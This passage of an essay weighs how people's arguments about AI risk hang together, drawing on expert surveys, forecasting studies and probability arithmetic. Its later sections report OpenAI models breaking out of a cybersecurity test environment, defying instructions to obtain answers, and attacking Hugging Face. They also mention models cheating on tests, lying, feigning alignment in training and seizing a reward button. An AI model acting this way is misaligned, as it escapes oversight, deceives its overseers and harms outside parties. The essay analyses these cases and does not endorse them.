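Some of these links are reasonable. Anyone who thinks existing methods can't produce AGI has reason to think it is far away, and anyone who thinks it is far away should see less point in working on its safety now. The link with the off switch is harder to defend, because when AGI arrives has no obvious bearing on whether people could turn it off. It resembles the link between fallout and warheads that puzzled Jervis. But the statement that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a forecast with a judgment about whether to worry, so a respondent who expected AGI soon and trusted the off switch might have agreed with it because she wasn't worried.

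The survey was also small. Judging from Field's p-values, only about 80 people answered each pair of questions, so a measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. Fair assessors would reach unanimity much more often if the true correlation were about 0.5 than if it were about 0.1.

Two of Field's results don't fit neatly into either worldview. Respondents who thought AGI was too far away to worry about were barely more eager than others to build it soon (a correlation of 0.09, which could easily be chance). Field also writes that opinions on AI welfare correlate minimally with other beliefs, yet their correlation with belief in self-preservation drives was 0.33, as strong as any listed above. That link makes some sense, because a being that wants to survive has a better claim to moral concern than a tool.

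### Whether there are two camps

Correlations alone can't show that people fall into two groups, because the same statements would still correlate if opinions on AI varied smoothly from relaxed to alarmed, with most people in the middle. The spread of the answers doesn't distinguish these patterns either. Ratings of "future AIs will be tools without their own goals" had a standard deviation of 1.07. It would have been 1.0 if respondents had split evenly between 2 and 4, and 1.1 if 40% had answered 3, 20% each had answered 2 and 4, and 10% each had answered 1 and 5. Field built the network diagram of the beliefs from the statements with the strongest correlations, so it will look more clustered than the full set of answers.

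The mix of professions also explains part of the pattern. Safety researchers were about a tenth of the sample, and they rejected both the off switch and the claim that risks are overstated far more firmly than everyone else. Combining these two groups would produce a correlation of roughly 0.15 between the two answers, even if they were unrelated within each group.

Field's totals show that at most 17% of respondents could have held a completely sceptical package, because only 17% agreed that safety work often wastes time. At most 27% could have held a completely worried package, because only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce AGI. These packages exclude the statement about AI welfare, which isn't about risk. The true shares could be close to zero.

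The same kind of arithmetic shows that many respondents had mixed opinions. Since 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were overstated, at least 20% must have thought both, assuming the same people answered both questions. The two views are consistent, because a danger can be smaller than people say and still deserve attention. Similarly, 51% wanted the world to develop AGI soon or as fast as possible, so at least about a quarter must have wanted this while also thinking researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

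### Familiarity with safety research

Field also asked how well respondents knew ideas from AI safety, including scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) and instrumental convergence (the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on). Most respondents (63%) had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but in the body that figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

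People who knew AI safety concepts were less likely to hold the views of the "tool" camp. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

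People who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, though, and safety researchers know the vocabulary from their work. Familiarity with the "AI alignment problem", a much better-known phrase, was only weakly related to any of the beliefs. Technical knowledge may make people less worried. Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, an advanced topic in statistics, were more likely to think AGI is too far away to worry about (0.28).

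Field had respondents read one of four short passages and then rate the nine statements again. Three of the passages were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, possibly by chance, and the four passages had similar effects. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, one might expect a clear explanation by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, to raise concern more than an unrelated article. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test of what a real education in the subject would do.

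### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) to find out why thoughtful people disagree about AI. FRI recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, both groups read, argued online, held video calls with opponents and summarised one another's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

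The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
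| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being because of AI, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year by which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics shared some of the concerned group's beliefs. They thought powerful AI was slightly more likely this century than the concerned group did, and they expected a good deal of harm in the long run. One sceptic wrote that a 1% risk is a high risk. The two groups' median dates for AI displacing humans were four centuries apart, which explains why they nearly agreed about the next thousand years but disagreed strongly about this century.

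Rosenberg and colleagues identify four other questions that divided them:

- how long AI will take to go far beyond human abilities in every relevant domain
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing every living human would remain difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the dangers

These questions are partly separate. The goals an AI system learns depend on its training, while the difficulty of killing everyone depends on factors such as how many people live in remote places. But the answers are also linked, because an AI system far more capable than people would find it easier both to kill them and to defeat their countermeasures. Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to broader assumptions. The sceptics started from the belief that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from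 the extinctions of large mammals after humans arrived on most continents, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

FRI's way of choosing participants could make the groups look more uniform than their members were. Suppose that a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, and that everybody puts the chance of each at either 80% or 20%, as if by tossing a coin. A person's probability of catastrophe is the product of her four numbers. With three high answers and one low one it is

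0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 10.2%

and with one high answer and three low ones it is 0.64%. FRI chose sceptics who had put the risk of extinction below 1%, and concerned participants whom it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. If it had chosen from this imaginary population by those limits, 80% of the concerned group and 20% of the sceptics would have given the high answer to each of the four questions. The groups would seem to hold opposite packages. Yet nobody in the example linked one question to another, and four out of five people in each group would have one answer that favoured the other side.

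The real participants may have been either more or less uniform than that. Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the project's published data and code, lists individual forecasts under aliases, so other researchers could check how each person's answers fit together. But the file covers forecasts of AI risk if certain events happen, not every consideration a person might have had.

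### Why the forecasters hardly moved

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and officials were starting to take the risks seriously. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered theirs. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the project, therefore presents it as a test of the limits of such collaborations.

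Both groups could summarise their opponents' arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle. They also didn't disagree mainly about the next few years. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change people's minds about the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Averaging over both possible answers, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the result would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

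Evidence that settled one group's doubts would also often not settle the other's. The sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the concerned group's were about progress in alignment. For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take this as a sign that their peers had learned something important than simply conform.

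Participants' failure to revise their forecasts isn't by itself evidence of belief overkill. Most of the concerned participants had worked on AI for some time and had presumably already heard the main objections, and a person has no reason to change her forecast when she hears an argument she has already taken into account. A better test would be whether learning something about one question changes her answers to unrelated ones, as it did for the students in the libel case.

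FRI now runs a regular panel that could provide such a test. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a September 2026 Bloomberg article, FRI asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for numerical predictions about AI and measures their accuracy over time. In late spring 2026 it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population. The article concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds are still worryingly high. Repeated answers from the same people could show whether bad news about alignment, for example, also makes them more pessimistic about an unrelated topic, such as the quality of regulators. Group medians can't show this, because they may stay the same while individuals change in opposite directions.

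### Researchers who expect good outcomes and fear very bad ones

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger survey, which 2,778 published AI researchers answered in October 2023. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, also wrote the essay on holes in the case for catastrophe that was compared with other texts earlier. The survey asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run results for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

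Most of the researchers (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists (about a third of everyone surveyed) still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Overall, 64% of the researchers gave some probability to both extremes.

People can give mixed forecasts like these without having mixed reasons. An optimist might think every argument about AI favours her side and still allow a 5% chance that she is wrong. The question's five boxes may also have encouraged people to spread their answers. If so, the effect was probably small, because people asked directly about extinction or severe disempowerment gave it an average probability of 16%, compared with 9% for the "extremely bad" box.

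Other answers from the survey are closer to real concessions. When Grace and colleagues asked how far people's concerns about AI come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% of researchers answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". When asked about research that reduces AI's risks, 70% thought society should give it more priority. Different random samples answered the two questions, but if both samples represent the same researchers, at least a quarter would blame much of the concern on misunderstanding and still want safety research to get more priority.

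Grace and colleagues also found that answers depend heavily on wording. Their respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance to the full automation of every occupation only by 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. People whose forecasts shift by seven decades with the wording may not have firm opinions. If so, part of the variation in their answers is random noise, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. If noise accounts for 40% of the variation in each of two answers, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as 0.3. Field's modest correlations may therefore understate how closely the beliefs go together.

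According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace ran a fourth edition of the survey in 2024, and the December 2024 figures that Hanania cites may come from it. The median in those figures is 10%, twice the 5% that researchers gave to the "extremely bad" outcome in 2023. But one of the 2023 survey's direct questions about extinction also had a median of 10%, so the rise may come from a difference in question wording.

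Opinions about policy may have moved further. In 2023, 35% of researchers said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said the same of faster progress. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The questions in the two surveys differ, and a majority for slowing down can include people who fear extinction, fear unemployment or just want better tests.

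### Who answers and what researchers compare

Estimates of AI risk depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, the median respondent put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment between 40% and 60%, while the median AI researcher had answered 5% to a similar question in 2023. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, and also to differences in the question and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

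Who takes part in a survey affects the correlations between beliefs as well as the averages. A survey of only worried people would find weak links between their beliefs, because their answers would vary little. A study that recruited from both extremes and left out the middle, as FRI did, would find strong links. Field's 10% response rate could have either effect, since worried experts and irritated sceptics might each have been especially keen to reply.

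Correlations between ratings of AI's risks and benefits are also hard to interpret, because researchers can calculate them across people or across uses of AI. Suppose many people rate three uses from 0 to 10. On average, they give medical scans a risk of 3 and a benefit of 9, advertising 5 and 5, and aiming missiles 9 and 2. The correlation between these averages is −0.96, but it only shows that the uses rated riskier on average were also rated less beneficial on average. Evidence for the affect heuristic would have to come from comparing individuals, for instance if people who rated medical scans as riskier than other people did also rated them as less beneficial.

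Finally, a survey about extinction can miss the views of people who care more about other issues. In *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) examine the dispute between researchers who worry about losing control of AI and researchers who worry about harms it already causes, such as discrimination. They argue that the two supposed camps overlap, disagree internally and leave out many views. Members of the second group generally think that uncontrollable AI is very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future, but they also distrust technology companies and support many of the same regulations as the first group. If a questionnaire asked only about the probability of extinction, such a researcher would give an answer similar to Andreessen's, although she may want strict rules for the companies he invests in.

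## What people said after one of their arguments failed

An essay or a survey answer shows a person's reasons at one moment, while statements from different dates can also show what she does when one of those reasons fails. Losing a reason should make her somewhat less confident if she based her conclusion on her reasons, but if she chose the conclusion first, she will tend to find a new reason and stay just as confident.

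Suppose she starts at even odds and has three independent reasons to expect a catastrophe, each of which doubles the odds. The odds are then 8 to 1, or 89%, and when one reason fails they drop to 4 to 1, or 80%. A new reason of the same strength would bring her back to 89%, which is legitimate if she has just found the evidence for it. If she knew that evidence all along, she should have been 94% sure before the first one failed. In that case, if she is still at 89%, she either undercounted her reasons earlier or is overcounting them now.

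People can also stay confident for innocent reasons. The failed argument may have carried little weight. In the earlier example of a power station with five independent obstacles, removing one obstacle only lowers the chance of a delay from 99.8% to 99.2%. Other evidence may have arrived in the meantime, or critics may have misread the original argument. To rule out these explanations, a critic needs a dated statement in which the person relied on the argument and a record of how confident the person was before and after it failed, but both are seldom available in public disputes.

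### Powerful AI as a distant prospect

Many experts in Field's survey thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. That view became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents planned and carried out the attack on Hugging Face without human direction. Scott Alexander recalls an older version of this view in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* on Astral Codex Ten. Sceptics used to say that AI would matter only if somebody "magically" obtained billions of dollars of computing power, scaled AI systems up a thousand times and stopped them making things up. Companies then did the first two by ordinary means and made good progress on the third. Alexander doesn't name these sceptics, so readers can't check what they said next.

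Matthew Barnett, a researcher and one of the more prolific critics of AI pessimism, left a better record. In March 2022 he disputed a claim that there were almost no arguments for expecting advanced AI only after 2100, and pointed to some of his own. Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets* reprints the exchange and answers that he had given reasons AI might take longer than it otherwise would, but had not combined them into a forecast. In April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread he began in 2020, he listed some ideas that made him more optimistic about AI and less keen on heavy regulation. In *Matthew Barnett's shortform*, he argues that even AI systems with the wrong goals would probably seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, because trade would serve them better than a violent takeover. He adds that he isn't claiming AI will never become smarter than humans.

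A critic could say that Barnett replaced one reason for optimism with another, first that AI was far away and then that it would be harmless when it arrived. But the 2022 tweet was about timing, and he didn't say there that his optimism depended on it. He may have held the argument about trade all along. He also thinks that alignment looks easier than pessimists had claimed, so he has at least two reasons for optimism, and either might be enough on its own. Jervis called these excess reasons. They make the test hard to apply because a person who loses one can reasonably remain an optimist.

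Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor relied more directly on the argument that change would be slow. They later accepted that restrictions on access have some limited value, which is a small move towards the other side. But they attach no probabilities to their view, so readers can't tell whether their confidence fell.

Other people opposed a pause in 2023 because they thought it would do more good later, when AI could help with alignment research. Alexander thinks this argument has held up and that the right time is now. He also notes its weakness. AI will always be better next year, so the argument can justify waiting until it is too late. Anyone who uses it should therefore say in advance what they are waiting for. Amodei's explanation of why he rejected a pause in 2023 but now wants a slowdown fits this argument. But he gave it three years later, and people's memories of their earlier opinions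 tend to drift towards their present ones, as the students' did in the libel experiment.

### Whether AI would grasp human values

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, accused several leading pessimists of failing to revise their views. They were Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Many people had already claimed that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand human values and that language models had proved it wrong. Barnett rejected that version, and his own charge depends on separating three things:

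- understanding human values, which an AI system might do without telling anybody what it knows
- specifying them, which means having a usable procedure that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would
- caring about them, which means acting to bring about the outcomes that rate highly

Barnett argued that MIRI should be somewhat less pessimistic because specifying human values, one of the two difficulties it had described, had turned out to be easier than it had thought. In a 2016 paper, Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task." In a talk the next year, he described the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. By 2023, GPT-4 usually did what people meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions. Barnett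 didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, and he agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand them.

Soares answered by pointing to his earlier statement, in the abstract of the same paper, that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. He had also said that most of the alignment problem lay in getting a powerful AI system to pursue any chosen aim at all. He didn't think GPT-4 had solved even the smaller part, describing the right aim. In his view, knowing to call an ambulance for a woman in labour when your car has a flat tyre is easy compared with describing what is good so precisely that a superintelligence could pursue the description to its limit without disaster.

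If Soares is right about the proportions, he had little to revise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have a 50% chance of specifying good values and a 10% chance of getting an AI system to pursue them, and that they need to do both. The chance of success is 5%. If language models solved the first problem completely, the chance of success would double to 10%, but the chance of failure would fall only from 95% to 90%. Soares could fairly call himself almost as pessimistic as before.

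He also explained why outsiders might have misjudged how much each argument mattered to him. When he wanted to show that there was a problem at all, he usually began with the fragility of human values, because most audiences needed that step first. An argument can therefore be prominent in someone's talks but have little influence on his beliefs. Listeners who don't realize this will expect him to change his mind more than he has reason to when the argument fails.

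Yudkowsky responded in May 2024 by adding a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, his 2007 essay about a wish-granting device. The device may respond to a wish to get somebody's mother out of a burning building by throwing her out. He wrote that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He said its point was how much information a full description of human values would contain, and that it wasn't about AI.

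Barnett replied that he had never made that accusation. He argued that if somebody had a reliable procedure for rating outcomes, developers would only need to make an AI system care about the procedure's ratings, which is simpler than making it care about everything people value. Yudkowsky answered that nobody knows how to do that either, and that if the procedure were a person pressing a button, the system might drug the person or seize the button. This is a serious objection to Barnett's hopes for alignment, but it supports the claim that it is hard to make an AI system care about human values, while Barnett had asked about the difficulty of specifying those values.

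Much of the dispute is about what "human values" means. Barnett meant the judgments ordinary people make when asked, which GPT-4 can imitate. Soares wanted something that careful people might work out only indirectly and after long reflection. Barnett thought this raised the standard after the fact, since the 2007 essay refers to the judgments that "you would make."

Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would handle language so well before it could match humans at general science, and he called this "an update to some of our models of AI." In 2010, Yudkowsky had praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If language had come last, people would have had no time to use it for alignment, so its early arrival is good news in that respect, but it may be bad news if it means that AI is advancing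 faster than expected. Bensinger didn't say how it changed his estimate of the risk.

Readers who reviewed Barnett's post a year later disagreed about who had argued badly. One thought the whole community had changed its mind between 2007 and 2023, and the replies to Barnett were defensive and attacked claims he hadn't made. Another blamed his confrontational tone for the lack of progress. Barnett stood by his thesis but regretted his careless wording.

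Soares gave his main reason for pessimism in his 2016 abstract, so he didn't invent it to replace one that GPT-4 had proved wrong. But a narrower version of Barnett's charge still holds. MIRI's writers had presented specifying values as a real difficulty, and when it began to look easier, they spent more effort denying that they had relied on that difficulty than saying how much difference the change made.

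### Before and after the Hugging Face intrusion

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test when they broke out of their test environment. OpenAI didn't notice for several days, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*.

Several people had found the behaviour of earlier models reassuring. In January 2026, Jan Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that alignment increasingly looked solvable. But he also listed bad signs, including a model that cheated on programming tests and another that lied a lot. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his warning that a solvable problem still has to be solved. A bad incident is therefore compatible with what he had said.

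Barnett made a riskier prediction in his 2023 post, where he said he didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at filling the cauldron or any similar task. Alexander points out that the test told the OpenAI models to use the intended method, and they tried to get the answers instead. This counts against Barnett's view that models generally do what people mean. It doesn't match the cartoon either, because the broom did exactly what Mickey told it to, while the models broke an explicit instruction in order to succeed.

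Richard Hanania, an essayist who leans towards optimism, granted that the incident gave people reasons for concern, but argued in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (2026) that critics were drawing too much from it. He compared most of the worrying incidents to crash tests of cars without seatbelts, airbags or automatic brakes, which would show many deaths but reveal little about cars on the road. This is a fair point about the safety of ordinary products, but a weaker defence of the company that ran the test, because the AI got outside the test environment and affected an outside party.

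Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research and worries about misalignment himself, made a similar point against his own side. Many people he knew said the incident proved that current alignment techniques don't work. He called this argument invalid because he suspected OpenAI had never applied those techniques to some of the models involved. Alexander noted that this was only a guess, and that OpenAI had so far said only that the models lacked their usual filters against hacking. Shlegeris wasn't sure alignment training would have prevented the attack, but he feared that people who overclaimed would look foolish later.

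Other people took the incident as support for what they already wanted. Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, which benefits when more people use open models (those whose weights anyone can download). Such models are hard to keep from hackers, so an attack by AI would seem to be a reason for caution about them. Delangue instead shared commentary praising a Chinese open model for heroically defending his company. Alexander says the model only analysed the records after the attack had succeeded, and didn't identify the culprit. It was still useful, since the leading closed models had refused to help.

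Platformer collected three dismissals of the incident by social media users. One called it a marketing stunt, another said that software has no intentions, and a third said that the models were repeating stories about hackers from their training data. The first explanation fits badly with the third, which accepts that the attack was real. But three different people gave these explanations, so they aren't evidence that anyone switched reasons. Similarly, when critics complain that AI pessimists reach one conclusion by many incompatible arguments, those arguments may come from different people.

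If bad behaviour is evidence of danger, good behaviour must be evidence of safety, though it may be much weaker evidence. Some pessimists accept it as evidence about present systems. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for Anthropic staff, grants that most current language models are "pretty well aligned." Others think good behaviour is weak evidence about future systems. In *genericmodel's shortform*, the pseudonymous genericmodel is puzzled by colleagues who became more optimistic as models behaved better. The writer says it was obvious three years earlier that training on human feedback would seem to work for quite a long time, and that the danger would come later, for instance from systems that pretend to be aligned during training.

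This position can be consistent. Suppose that a model behaves well in 95% of tests if its successors will be safe, and in 90% if they will be dangerous. Someone who starts at 50% should raise her probability of danger to 67% after one bad result, but lower it only to 49% after one good result. Twenty independent good results should still lower it from 50% to 25%. A pessimist who wants to avoid that conclusion has to argue that the results aren't independent, perhaps because one hidden cause, such as a model that detects when it is being tested, could produce all twenty.

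In 2021, Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that an AI system would start plotting before it realised that it should hide this. He predicted that its operators would then explain the plotting away or be relieved when it stopped. On this view, a long record without visible plotting should be mildly good news, unless the systems were too weak to plot.

The same rule applies to optimists. Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for treating the mildness of the attack as reassuring, and compares this to deciding that a cancer isn't serious because its first symptom is a cough. He is right that one mild case is little evidence about how bad the worst ones could be. But a devastating first attack would have been evidence that rogue AI is very harmful, so a mild one must be at least slight evidence that it isn't.

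### People who changed their minds

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had not dismissed the danger but took it less seriously than many pessimists did. After the intrusion, he said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". He also said that OpenAI had paused training and that AI development might have to slow to give society time to adapt. Alexander finds this shock odd in someone who had read the literature on AI risk, and allows that Altman may have been performing concern. The pause is harder to dismiss because it costs OpenAI money, though Alexander would change his mind if the company turned out to have had other reasons for it.

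Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Alexander's co-authors on *AI 2027*, by contrast became more optimistic. Shortly after the intrusion, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI progress. Kokotajlo said that this made good plans more likely, and Alexander calculates that it raised Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival by a few percentage points. Alexander agreed. In 2023 he had doubted that people would respond sensibly to the first AI systems they caught misbehaving, but he now thinks that early incidents may give humanity a few extra chances. He still expects a real superintelligence to avoid giving such a warning. Soares called the letter too little and too late, in Alexander's paraphrase. This isn't necessarily stubbornness, since the signatories asked for tools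 to slow AI down and the letter doesn't commit anybody to using them.

Some revisions were smaller. In September 2021, Yudkowsky compared banning advanced AI to banning modern metalworking. Nine days later he wrote that he had "updated somewhat" because the researcher Carl Shulman had pointed out that the most advanced chips depend on a single supply chain. Yudkowsky thought this might make controls possible with the level of cooperation seen in the First World War rather than the Second, though perhaps not for long. In the same discussion, Richard Ngo said he had been closer to Yudkowsky's view of machine intelligence before the GPT models appeared. He added that his new view deserved less credit for explaining their success because he had adopted it afterwards.

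People find it easier to revise their beliefs towards a view they already hold. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who already distrusted AI companies to regulate themselves before the intrusion, and who became much more confident in that view afterwards. That change may be reasonable, but it is weaker evidence of the writer's openness than Kokotajlo's good news is of his.

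A handful of cases can't show how common these responses are. Even if five optimists chosen at random had each lost an argument and none had replaced it, 45% of optimists could still habitually replace lost arguments, because a sample like that would turn up about one time in twenty. The people described here also weren't chosen at random. They write a great deal, and their disputes attracted attention because somebody had accused them of refusing to change their minds or because they had publicly changed them. People who quietly drop an argument are missing from these cases because they leave no statement to compare.

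## When a uniform view of AI risk is justified

Someone whose answers about AI all support the same side can defend herself against the charge of belief overkill. She can say that one claim settles most of the questions, that any one of her reasons would be enough, that her conclusion requires every step on her list, or that one consideration is so important that the rest hardly matter. Optimists and pessimists can both use these defences, but each commits them to a claim that a critic can check.

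### One claim that settles many questions

Yudkowsky and Soares say that their answers to objections "all echo each other", and most of the answers rest on their claim that training gives people little control. If that claim is true, it hardly matters whether an optimist imagines an AI finding people fascinating or keeping them as partners, because each story depends on the AI wanting one unusual thing. Someone who rejects many such stories is therefore applying a single judgment to all of them.

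An optimist can say the same of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is a normal technology. If AI changes society as slowly as earlier technologies did, companies will find faults while the stakes are small, legislators will have time to act and defenders will have time to prepare.

People who use this defence can't also count the length of their list as support. Suppose a woman is 70% sure of her central claim and draws ten answers from it. The answers only repeat the claim, so she should stay near 70% sure of her conclusion, or a little higher if it could be true without the claim. If she instead treated each answer as separate evidence that doubled the odds of her conclusion, she could go from even odds to 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%.

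She also has to defend the claim where it applies to things other than AI. AI Impacts' list of ten arguments for AI risk includes the argument that people dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so AI with better abilities would dominate people. One counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't seem to have dominated them. Another objection is that arguments about highly competent agents with bad goals seem to apply to corporations too. Carlsmith (2021) partly answers this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by arguing that human abilities still limit corporations and human values still guide them.

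Finally, the claim justifies a uniform view only if it bears on every question the view covers. Yudkowsky and Soares can't infer from a claim about training how soon powerful AI will arrive or how many patients would die during a delay. Similarly, slow change wouldn't show that training gives AI systems the goals their developers intend. Each camp needs other reasons for its answers to those questions, and agreement among those answers is harder to justify.

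### One route that is enough

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explained in August 2019 why he was more hopeful than researchers at MIRI. One reason, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, was that there are several "saving throws", or chances to avert disaster. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, summarised them in a special edition of the Alignment Newsletter: there may be no problem at all, people may be able to deal with it with a little effort, or they may agree not to build dangerous systems. Any one of these would be enough. Christiano concluded that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by roughly 10%.

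A list like this can support a confident conclusion even if no item on it is strong. Suppose an optimist lists five independent ways disaster could be averted, each with a 37% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 90%, by the same arithmetic as for the power station with five obstacles. She can expect each one to fail and still be 90% sure of a good outcome. A pessimist who lists independent ways to fail can be just as sure of a bad one. In both cases, every item on the list points the same way, though none is exaggerated.

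This assumes that the items are independent. Suppose there is a 15% chance that AI systems deceive people so well that all five saving throws fail together, while each still has a 37% chance of succeeding overall. The chance of rescue then drops from 90% to 80%, so the risk doubles. The items on Christiano's list could fail together in this way. Bergal (2019), in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, reports that Christiano might change his views after seeing whether future AI systems became deceptive. Widespread deception would show that there was a problem and make it less likely that a little effort would solve it.

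Pessimists' lists of arguments have the same weakness. AI Impacts warns in a footnote that its ten arguments often don't describe independent scenarios or rely on independent evidence, and that some describe the same path to the same catastrophe in different terms. A pessimist who treated them as ten separate routes would count some dangers twice.

Having many routes to catastrophe also means that closing one may barely reduce the risk. One reader of Shah's newsletter imagined that AI, biological threats and nuclear war would each guarantee a catastrophe, so removing one or even two of them would achieve nothing. If AI could go wrong by five independent routes, each with a 50% chance, the risk would be 97%, and completely closing one route would lower it only to 94%. A pessimist who believes this can consistently call for a halt, which would close all the routes at once. But she shouldn't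 expect much from a measure that closes only one, such as a better test for deception.

### A chain in which every step must hold

Carlsmith, who worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, divided the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He gave each step a probability assuming the earlier ones had come true. Soares added his own off-the-cuff numbers in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

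| Step | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI systems that plan, understand power and beat the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
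| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% |

By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

A product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor. Anyone who thinks this catastrophe is more likely than not must put every step above 50%, given the steps before it, so Soares's conclusion requires his column to be one-sided. An optimist has less justification for rejecting every step. Carlsmith reached 5% with four of his six steps above 50%, and a single step at 5% would have been enough to keep the risk that low. Someone who gave all six steps 5% would put the risk at 1 in 64 million, which is far more doubt than an optimistic conclusion requires.

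This explains why a pessimist's answers agree, but it doesn't show that she reached them fairly, because someone who started from the conclusion would give the same answers.

Yudkowsky thinks that multiplying the probabilities of successive steps often makes events look much too unlikely, and he calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his three reasons. People judge the probability of a later step as it looks today, instead of assuming that the earlier steps have already happened. They forget that other routes may lead to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of steps can make anything look improbable.

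A small example shows how much the first mistake can matter. Suppose that a catastrophe requires three steps, and that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Each step has a 90% chance if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Today every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying these figures gives 12.5%. The correct answer is almost three times as high:

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

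A forecaster can get the same answer by multiplying steps if she updates as she goes. Once the first step has happened, alignment is 90% likely to be hard, so the second step has a chance of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. After two steps, the third has a chance of 89%, and

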